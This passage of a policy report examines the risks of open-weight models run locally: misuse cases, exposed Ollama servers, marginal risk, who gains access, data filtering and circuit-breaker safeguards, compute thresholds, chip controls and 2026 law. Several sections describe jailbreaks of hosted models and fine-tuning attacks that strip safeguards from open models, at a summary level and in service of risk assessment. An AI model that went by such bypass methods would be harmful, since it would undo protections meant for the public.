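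The LameHug malware had real targets, but it relied on a hosted model rather than a local one. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported that attackers had emailed it to government bodies, and linked it with moderate confidence to a Russian state hacking group. The malware sent requests to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes open models. The host could in principle cut off that access. The attackers could have avoided this risk by running the model themselves, since it would fit on a good gaming card.

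A more recent case is harder to classify. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August 2026. An "open-source agent" may be only the software that directs a model, and the model could be open or closed. Axios does not say where the model ran.

The clearest harm from local models involves images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, reported in 2023 that offenders were generating such images with openly released models on their own computers. In one month it found more than 20,000 AI-generated images on a single forum and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal under British law. Some depicted real victims of earlier abuse. Offenders could produce the images offline, where no company could detect them. This evidence comes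 from image models that run on ordinary graphics cards and does not depend on the latest language models.

Closed models have a substantial record of misuse. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks. The 2025 espionage campaign also used a closed model, despite the model's safeguards.

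The public record must miss a larger share of local misuse than of hosted misuse, though nobody knows how much larger, so these cases don't show that attackers prefer closed models. Anthropic could describe the espionage campaign because it had logs. When someone uses a local model, investigators learn about it only if they seize the computer, find traces of the model in malware, or hear from the user.

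### Local installations open to strangers

Local models can also put their owners at risk. Programs that run them, such as Ollama, normally accept requests only from the same machine. Some guides suggest changing this setting so that the owner can reach the model from a phone or another computer, but a mistake can expose the model to the whole internet.

In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported 175,000 Ollama hosts that anyone could reach, according to TecnoAndroid. The count covers hosts seen over several months in 130 countries, so they may not all have been open at once, and it doesn't show how many were broken into. TecnoAndroid says strangers could use these machines to run code and connect to other services, but SentinelOne found that only about half had models set up to use tools. On the rest, a stranger could still use the owner's chip and electricity.

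Owners of open installations also weaken oversight unintentionally. An attacker who uses a stranger's model needs no account, pays nothing and leaves the owner's network address in any record of outgoing traffic. The owner can prevent this by restoring the default setting and using an encrypted connection for remote access.

A hosting company can fix a security flaw on all its servers at once, but every owner of a local installation has to install the update. In May 2026, the security company Cyera found a flaw in Ollama that let outsiders steal pieces of data and login details without a password. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and about 300,000 servers were at risk until a fix became available.

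Downloaded model files can also be dangerous, because some older formats can contain code that runs as soon as a program loads the file. In 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two such files on Hugging Face that had passed the site's automatic checks. Newer formats store only data. Coding models also sometimes invent the names of software packages, and criminals can publish malicious code under those names. TecnoAndroid cites a study of 576,000 code samples in which open-weight models invented packages 21.7% of the time, compared with 5.2% for closed models. That risk depends on how good the model is, and would remain if a company hosted it.

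### Has harm increased?

Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults in June and September 2026 whether they had experienced cyber incidents, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports no detectable increase. The first poll took place around the launch of Claude Fable 5, and GLM-5.3 had been out for several weeks by the second. If capable models had caused a large increase in attacks on ordinary people over the summer, the polls should have shown it.

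The incident polls could not detect a small rise. Another survey in the series, by Ipsos (2026), had 2,021 respondents and a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) reports that a later one had 2,015 respondents, chosen from a panel that Ipsos recruits by randomly selecting addresses. If the incident polls were of similar size and 10% of adults reported an incident in June, the September figure would have had to rise by about 1.9 points, or roughly 5 million people, to stand out from chance.

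The polls also miss attacks on companies, hospitals and governments unless individuals notice the effects, and they miss victims who don't know someone has stolen their data. Even a clear rise would not have shown whether the attackers used AI, or whether the model was open or closed.

Another fear is that AI might help novices make dangerous pathogens. In 2026, the research organisation Active Site published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. They spent up to eight weeks on laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus, without handling a dangerous one.

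In the AI group, 5.2% of people (about four) completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The biggest was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

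This trial is much better evidence than a score on biology questions, because it measured what people did in a laboratory. But so few participants finished that it could have missed a large effect. With groups of this size, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 22%. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, and it tested models from mid-2025. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, is about as capable as a closed model from the end of that year.

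Hugging Face's experience is evidence that these models can also help defenders. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems in July 2026 and that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He says a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

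A real defender found an open model useful under pressure, but the case does not establish how the defence would have gone with a closed model, or whether defenders gain more than attackers overall. Hugging Face also has far more AI expertise than a hospital, so Papadatos's objection applies especially to organisations that would struggle to use an open model.

### Marginal risk

None of these findings alone says how much harm a particular release adds. For that, an analyst has to compare two situations:

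marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not

An assessment of the first situation should count both the attacks that the new model makes possible and those that defenders use it to prevent. In the second situation, attackers still have ordinary hacking tools, older open models and hosted models, including any whose safeguards they can bypass.

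In an invented example, attackers succeed 50 times a year without the release. With it, they would succeed 65 times, but defenders use the model to prevent 5 of those attacks, leaving 60. The marginal risk is 10 successful attacks a year. Attributing all 60 to the new model would greatly exaggerate its effect, but the additional 10 still count even though 50 would have happened anyway.

*There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) argues that opportunistic criminals already do well enough with flaws that are years old. Sanabria, a security practitioner, says they use AI to improve fraudulent emails, copy websites and carry out parts of attacks, but he has seen no increase in attacks on previously unknown flaws. If he is right, models that can find new flaws have so far added little for these criminals. He expects them to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job. The Firefox experiment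 suggests this could happen first with attacks built from public repairs, since it produced such attacks at a price many criminals could pay.

Estimates of the added risk from an open model also depend on which closed model attackers could use instead. CAISI switched off the closed models' separate filters to measure the most they could do, but the public cannot switch those filters off. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, well below Opus 4.8's 38.1%, but it may be more useful to an attacker whom Anthropic's filters block. But The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many requests on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An open model adds less risk while closed models like these remain easy to misuse, and more as their developers fix them.

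In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did. Active Site's trial did not find that answers from mid-2025 models led to more success in the laboratory. The marginal risk is therefore uncertain, but these results do not justify treating it as zero.

The choice of starting date can also hide a gradual increase in risk. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, so an assessment of GLM-5.3 would normally count GLM-5.2 among the tools attackers already have. If each of five successive releases led to 10 more successful attacks a year, the marginal risk in every assessment would be 10 attacks a year, even though the total had risen by 50 a year since before the first release.

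## Who gains access, and who keeps an advantage

As AI gets cheaper, more people can afford a given level of capability, whatever they want to use it for. The richest companies can also do more with their money, so wider access does not by itself make access more equal.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe both changes in a model of training costs. A developer's money buys a number of arithmetic operations, and those operations produce a model of a certain performance:

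performance = f(g(dollars))

Here g is the price-performance of hardware and f is the efficiency of algorithms. As both improve over time, reaching a given performance takes less money (the access effect), and a given sum of money buys higher performance (the performance effect).

Suppose a score rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in effective compute. A small developer with $100,000 scores 50, and a large one with $100 million scores 80. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, they score 60 and 90. The small developer can now do what used to cost $1 million, but it is still 30 points behind the large one. After two more tenfold gains, it would reach 80, and the large developer would be at 110.

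The gap stays constant only under certain assumptions. In the basic model, budgets don't change, everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and developers use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax these assumptions and consider what happens when higher performance stops being useful. Applied to the invented example, each change gives a different result after one tenfold gain:

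| Assumption | Small developer | Large developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| Scores above 85 have no practical use | 60 | 85 | 25 |
| The large developer also spends ten times as much | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| The large developer keeps the new method secret | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| The large developer publishes its model's weights | 90 | 90 | 0 |

With the ceiling at 85, two more efficiency gains would shrink the gap to 5 points. Handwritten digit recognition is a real example, since programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and later progress hardly mattered. Frontier training budgets, however, have grown quickly. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

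The last row matters most for local models, because their users have not trained anything and depend on what developers publish and what fits in their machine's memory. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the lag for models that fit on a gaming card had not shrunk by early 2026, so these users were getting better models without catching up.

Even when everyone has the same model, people with more money can run more copies of it. If the price falls from $1 to 10 cents per million tokens, $10 buys 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, and $10 million buys 100 trillion instead of 10 trillion. The richer user can still buy a million times as many tokens. This advantage hardly matters for translating a letter, but it matters a great deal for searching millions of lines of code for flaws.

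### What the owner of a local model gains

The most obvious gain from running a model locally is privacy. A hosted model's provider receives every prompt and may keep it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company requires 30-day retention of customer data for that model so that it can investigate attempts to get around its safeguards. A hospital or law firm that uses the model therefore has to leave confidential text on another company's servers for a month.

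Prompts to a model on a local machine stay on that machine unless the owner connects the model to an outside service such as a search engine. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* that some companies believe using an open model makes their data public. The economist Frank Nagle calls this a misconception.

A downloaded model also works without an internet connection, for example on a ship or during a network failure. It can't look anything up while offline, which is a handicap for small models because they store fewer facts.

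A local model also stays the same until its owner replaces it, so a researcher can repeat an experiment years later with the same weights. Hosted services can change within weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks one way of bypassing the model's safeguards but also flags a larger number of harmless coding requests, which then go to the weaker Opus 4.8. A local user avoids such changes but misses any improvements.

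A local model needs no account and runs in any country for a user of any nationality. In June 2026, access to one of the best hosted models suddenly came to depend on the user's nationality.

### When hosted access stops

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The order included foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

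The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says the method revealed only flaws that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could also find. A group of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after an interruption of about 18 days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement as a fragile truce.

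Most Fable 5 customers had a better substitute than a local model, because Anthropic's other models stayed online. One of these, Opus 4.8, was stronger than anything they could have run on an ordinary computer. A local model would be far more valuable if a user or a whole country lost access to every leading provider at once, which did not happen here.

The second case began on 28 August, when OpenAI told SpaceX it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a programming tool SpaceX had just bought. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed a shutoff date of 12 November and ruled out new models for Cursor in the meantime. It said that Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before, so OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms.

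The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement. It will keep OpenAI's models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and add the more capable GPT-6 models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The agreement includes stronger protections on how customers use the models and their output, but the companies have published few details.

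Cursor's users would have had alternatives. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) notes that they could connect their own OpenAI accounts for some features or switch to another company's models. Cursor's co-founder said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of the tool's model traffic. Still, for three months these developers could not know whether a dispute between two companies would disrupt their work. Someone with a downloaded model avoids that uncertainty but has to accept a weaker model.

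### Who uses open models

The best-known figures on the use of open models come from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), and the market has changed since then. Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, an intermediary through which customers reach many companies' models. Between May and September 2025, closed models processed about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and earned over 95% of the revenue. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models.

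By June 2026 the venture investor Tunguz put the open-weight share on OpenRouter at 69.1%. Vercel, a company that provides tools for building applications, saw an even faster change on its own service for reaching different models. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports an open-weight share of 56% for August. An investment newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, gives Vercel's figures for the end of 2025 and for September 2026:

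| Platform | Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | May–September 2025 | about 20% | under 5% |
| OpenRouter | June 2026 | 69% | – |
| Vercel | end of 2025 | 7% | – |
| Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | – |
| Vercel | September 2026 | over 71% | about 23% |

In September, closed models processed less than 29% of Vercel's tokens but accounted for 77% of spending. A token from a closed model therefore cost, on average, about eight times as much as one from an open model, the same ratio as on OpenRouter a year earlier. Customers were moving most of their volume to open models but still paying far more to use closed models for some work.

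These platforms attract developers who like to compare and switch between models, so they are not typical of the whole market. Nagle and Yue's data covered just under 1% of it. Market share also depends heavily on how it is measured. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026) reports that Chinese developers, many of which publish their weights, supplied 73% of OpenRouter's tokens in a week of late 2026, while American models had 81% of app downloads in the third quarter.

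Even the Chinese share of OpenRouter's token volume is hard to determine. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives 111 trillion out of 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, for the week to 22 November. That figure seems to cover only the six Chinese models among the top nine, so it is probably a minimum and may not contradict the 73%.

None of these figures measures local use, because every token on OpenRouter or Vercel passes through a company's servers. Nagle and Yue point out that nobody can count local use centrally. Security companies found 175,000 Ollama installations exposed to the internet, but that number can't be used to estimate total local use, because properly configured installations are invisible from outside.

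### Why more people don't switch

Nagle and Yue estimate that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by replacing closed models with open ones that were cheaper and scored higher. They calculated the potential saving on OpenRouter and applied it to an estimated $35.1 billion for the whole market. Other estimates of the market's size and different ways of matching models give savings of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

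That probably overstates the waste. The calculation assumes that a model with a better benchmark score is at least as useful, but SemiAnalysis staff did not find this with Kimi K3. It also leaves out the cost of switching, which can be large for a company that has built its software around one model. Some customers may have good reasons to trust one supplier more than another, and Nagle and Yue's data cannot separate those reasons from habit or ignorance.

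Anyone running the model locally also has to buy a machine, pay for its electricity, choose a suitable copy of the model and keep the software secure. 4-bit quantisation degrades performance more on long texts in languages other than English, so some users get less from the same machine.

These obstacles are greatest where people have the least money. Nagle predicts that countries with little to spend will turn to open models, but this does not show that people there already run them locally. At 20 cents per million tokens, $10 buys 50 million tokens from a host, while a desktop with 128 GB of memory costs about $4,000. Falling prices are therefore more likely to give students and small businesses in poor countries a cheap hosted model than one they run themselves. They will still need an internet connection, a way to pay and a host willing to serve them.

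Local users also depend on the few developers that can afford to train strong models. These developers can keep their next models closed, which would leave local users with the last open release and further behind each year. Such a shift became somewhat less likely in late 2026, when Amazon released its first open-weight model and Nvidia planned more. But developers need a reason to keep giving models away. According to UA.News, Wei Sun of the research firm Counterpoint thinks open models may bring their makers cloud and hardware business, though lasting revenue remains uncertain.

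### Do local models spread power?

People who hope that local models will limit the power of the leading companies can point to the Fable 5 suspension. A government or company can switch off a hosted model for millions of people at once, but it cannot switch off copies on private machines. Competition from open models also limits what companies can charge for closed ones. A leaked 2023 Google memo, *We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI*, similarly warned that open models were quickly catching up. Pilz and colleagues suggest that individuals and small research groups may also find uses that no large company would pursue.

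The opposing view is that local models mostly spread abilities that the leaders had a year ago. The leaders keep their newest models and methods to themselves and own far more computing power. They can also use early profits to lower their costs, or build AI into products that customers find hard to leave. In trading or a lawsuit, where one side gains by beating the other, a slightly better model can be worth much more. Local models may therefore keep improving without improving their users' position against richer rivals.

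Which view is right depends on the task. Once a model is good enough to summarise documents or sort email, a better one adds little, and a local copy frees its owner from the provider. For discovering new software flaws or designing the next AI system, being first and running many copies matter more, so the leaders keep most of their advantage. Closed models still received 77% of spending on Vercel, which suggests that customers see a large difference for at least some of their work. But this is weak evidence about power, because habit and switching costs also keep customers paying.

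The leaders' advantage can also benefit others. Pilz and colleagues argue that companies with the best models could find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. In biology the lead may help much less, because even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker one helped design.

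## What rules and safeguards can still reach local models

Nobody can recall a model from a private machine or filter what it does there. Rules and safeguards can still apply to the developer before it publishes the weights, to the companies that sell chips and host models, and to whatever an attacker needs or targets.

### Testing before release

Developers can test what a model can do before deciding whether to publish its weights. For an open-weight model, the test should also cover what the model could do after other people train it further. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of it to be better at biology and hacking. It reported that even these versions stayed below the level it classes as high risk.

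Tests can also show that a model is less dangerous than people fear. In July 2026 the US and UK safety institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, K3 never ran code of its choice on a target, the most severe outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average.

A test result can go out of date because an owner can later give the same weights better tools or more tokens. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle much longer tasks when it had more tokens. Testers can allow for this by testing with more tokens and adding a safety margin, but a wide margin would also hold back models that would have done little harm.

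### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

A model can't reveal facts it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested in *Deep Ignorance* whether developers can keep facts out of a model by filtering its training text. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with all the text and some without documents related to biological weapons.

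The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of biology words, about 8% of the main training documents. A small language model then classified each flagged document as one to keep or remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. A stricter version skipped the second step and removed every flagged document.

The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model can score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version that does not show the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version and showed no measurable loss on tests of general knowledge.

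The researchers then acted as attackers, training the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with other safeguards, which in earlier studies had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

The computing for such an attack is cheap. Each run took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost $68 at $2 per chip-hour. Good training text may be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker who already had suitable text would avoid that expense.

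Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the researchers supplied a paper abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. The researchers point out that a person who can find such a paper can also read it without a model. But a model could still help by explaining the paper to a novice who doesn't understand it.

The experiment also used small models and multiple-choice questions. It does not rule out that a much larger model could work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

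Filtering is less promising against hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Z.ai writes on its model page for GLM-5.3 that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up the later stages of training. The company had also trained the model on cyber tasks, so the improvement was not purely a side effect of better coding. Even so, a developer could hardly remove everything useful for hacking and still have a good programming model.

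### Training a model to resist changes

Developers can also try to build safeguards into a finished model. In circuit breaking, the developer trains the model to change its internal activity on harmful text but keep it the same on harmless text, which disrupts the model's processing of the harmful subject.

In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking worked even when the prompt contained the answer, a case where filtering had failed. But it quickly stopped working after the researchers trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text, so an owner could remove the safeguard by accident. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave better protection against several attacks. No combination withstood further training on dangerous text when the prompt also contained the answer.

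The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training text, hoping the model would learn wrong facts. This barely slowed their attacks and often raised the filtered models' scores. The evidence therefore supports using these methods to make misuse harder, but not relying on them to publish a model that would be dangerous without them.

### Z.ai's 11-day delay

A developer can also delay releasing a model's weights. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. According to Axios, the company acknowledged in its statement on X that it could not control how people modify or use the model after release.

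Z.ai's own results help explain its caution. On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can build attacks on software, GLM-5.3 completed 130 of 869 tasks with the longer of two time limits, while GLM-5.2 completed 39. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

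The delay applied only to the weights. Customers could already pay to use the hosted model, although Z.ai limited the model's most sensitive exploit features to selected security partners.

Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights on 25 August, three days early, according to the Italian company noze's *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (2026). By 2 September, the full model had about 94,000 downloads and a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, had 441,000. Other people had already published several 4-bit copies. The download counts can include repeated and automated downloads, so they do not give the number of users.

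Even after the extra days, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic could still bypass the safeguards most of the time. The delay may have helped defenders more. Z.ai says its GLM models have found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, but it does not say how many of those its partners found during the 11 days.

### Training-compute thresholds

Some laws use the amount of computing that went into training a model to determine whether it needs closer attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The model's developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

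The Act gives free and open-source models a limited exemption. Their developers do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, though the Act does not forbid developers from publishing the weights of those models.

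A threshold is easy to apply because a developer can estimate the operations before training starts:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The weakness is that a fixed ability takes less and less computing to reach. Suppose a worrying ability first appears in a model that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations, four times the threshold. The table shows how much computing a later developer needs for the same ability at two of the rates given earlier, a halving every 8.4 months and the sixteenfold yearly fall for developers who are catching up:

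| Months later | Halving every 8.4 months | Sixteenfold fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 12 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.25 × 10²⁵ |
| 17 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.08 × 10²⁵ |

After 6 to 17 months, a developer can match the first model without crossing the threshold.

Distillation makes this even easier. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold. Training it for two passes over 800,000 answers from a stronger teacher, as in the earlier example, adds only 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.05%. A teacher with 37 billion active parameters needs about 3 × 10²⁰ operations to generate those answers. Even if regulators count all these operations, the total stays far below the threshold, although the student may reason much better than before.

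Sparse models also use less computing for their size. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion per token, so it would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its improvement came from later training. If that training used little computing compared with the original training, a compute threshold would barely distinguish the two models, even though GLM-5.3 scores more than twice as high on ExploitBench.

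The EU has some protection against this problem because the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, and it can change the threshold. But lowering the threshold would also bring in more harmless models. A compute threshold is therefore more useful for choosing which models to test first than for deciding which are dangerous.

### Controls on chips

Chip controls work best when a few buyers need many specialised chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent alone. Although an agency can examine a licence for 150,000 chips, it cannot examine everyone who buys a phone or a gaming PC, and most of these buyers have no dangerous purpose.

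Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worry that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could secretly train a large model together. At 4.5 bits per parameter, GLM-5.3 is about 424 GB and fits on one server with eight H100s. Inspectors could find every site with thousands of chips and still miss that server. Chip controls can slow the training of future models and limit how many copies someone runs, but they do little to stop someone from running a single copy of a model that is already public.

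Even large buyers can get around export controls. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers that rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it put export restrictions on Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that critics accuse of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

Some proposals would build controls into the chips themselves. In a location check, the chip answers messages from servers in known places, and the delay is used to calculate the chip's maximum distance from each server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The chip signs its answer with a secret key to prove its identity. Someone who extracts the key can fake the location, and Scher and Thiergart consider this the main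 security problem.

A more ambitious design puts a secure processor next to the AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could check what the chip is calculating or which other chips it connects to. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version could be ready for testing in less than two years and could be added to existing chips.

They also discuss limiting how fast groups of chips exchange data. For example, 128 chips could communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection would be enough for text answers but not for the much larger updates needed for joint training. This could help enforce a limit on training, but it deliberately allows inference, so it would not prevent misuse of a published model.

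Opponents of built-in controls worry about privacy and security. A location check could reveal where a customer keeps its machines, although Scher and Thiergart note that it might need to reveal only a general area. Nvidia argued in 2025 that back doors and remote "kill switches" would give hackers a way to attack its chips. That objection is weaker against a check that can only report a location. Privacy would be a much bigger problem with consumer devices, because they are often in people's homes.

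In late 2026 Nvidia began requiring some overseas cloud companies to verify the location of its chips. Members of Congress also wanted the annual defence bill to include parts of the Chip Security Act, which would require such checks on exported chips. The requirement had not become law by 1 December.

### Hosts and liability

Removing a model from a distribution site makes it harder for casual users to find, but anyone who has already downloaded it can post it elsewhere. Rules for companies that run models for paying customers are more useful because these companies can check identities and keep logs.

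Z.ai tries to reach such companies through its licence for GLM-5.3. Noze reports that any company that earns more than $10 billion in any 12 months, together with its affiliates, must pass a security review by Z.ai before selling access to the model. This condition covers only the largest hosts, which probably have the most controls already, and not smaller hosts or private owners. GLM-5.3-Flash has an ordinary MIT licence without the condition.

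Liability would make developers pay for some of the harm their models cause, giving them a reason to test before release. But a victim would have to connect the harm to a particular model, and a local user leaves few records. The developer may also be in another country. Liability could also lead small groups to stop publishing useful models because they cannot afford the legal risk.

The EU's new product liability rules, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt, treat software as a product. They exempt free and open-source software that its maker supplies outside commercial activity. In the United States, a group of business leaders was still calling for AI liability rules in November, according to Lau and colleagues.

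### Protecting the targets

Some defences work whichever model an attacker uses. Someone with instructions from a local model would still need physical material, and companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

AI can also help people evade this screening. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that their DNA looked unfamiliar, and screening software missed many of them. After its developers updated it, the software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. Updates can therefore improve screening, but they don't affect orders from companies that don't screen, or people who make DNA on their own equipment.

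Faster software updates are the closest equivalent in cybersecurity. The Firefox attack by Ament and colleagues worked because Mozilla published fixes before its users received them. Software makers can publish each fix at the same time as the update that contains it, and install updates automatically. The White House also launched a clearinghouse with companies in July 2026 to deal with software flaws, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

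Defenders can use the time before open models catch up, which on cyber tasks is roughly four to seven months. Suppose they get a new closed model on its release day and need one month to find the flaws, one month to write repairs and three months to get most users to install them. That takes five months in total:

| | Time needed | With a 4-month lag | With a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users install updates in 3 months | 5 months | 1 month late | 2 months early |
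| Users install updates in 2 weeks | 2.5 months | 1.5 months early | 4.5 months early |

In this example, faster installation gains two and a half months, while a delay like Z.ai's gains only 11 days. But many hospitals and factories cannot update their equipment in two weeks, so a longer delay would still help them.

The lead also helps only defenders who have access to the closed model. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the US government had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models. Restricting access makes leaks and misuse less likely but leaves fewer people looking for flaws.

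### The law in December 2026

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Act does not regulate people who run a model for purely personal purposes, though criminal law still applies to them.

No US federal law requires developers to get permission before publishing weights. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the government access certain models up to 30 days before release. In August, the White House showed companies a framework for testing them. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which cites American media reports, companies are to voluntarily submit closed US models with leading cyber abilities, while US open-weight models are exempt. The government could include open-weight models later if their abilities improve sharply.

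Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. But Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know what the framework covered. The voluntary reviews reportedly leave out open-weight models, but outsiders cannot confirm this from the text.

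American companies can also use Chinese open-weight models freely. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* reports that in November officials were considering a rule that would make companies disclose such use on their websites. They had not restricted the models themselves. Export law is of limited help because it generally does not cover technology that is already public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

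China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply mainly to services that companies offer to the public, so they hardly reach a model that someone runs privately. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, says China's rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. President Xi Jinping has supported open weights while stressing human control over AI.

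### Whether to restrict the most capable weights

Supporters of restrictions stress that a release can't be undone, even if the model later turns out to be dangerous. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned after GLM-5.3's launch that open models with leading cyber skills would probably lead to significantly more attacks.

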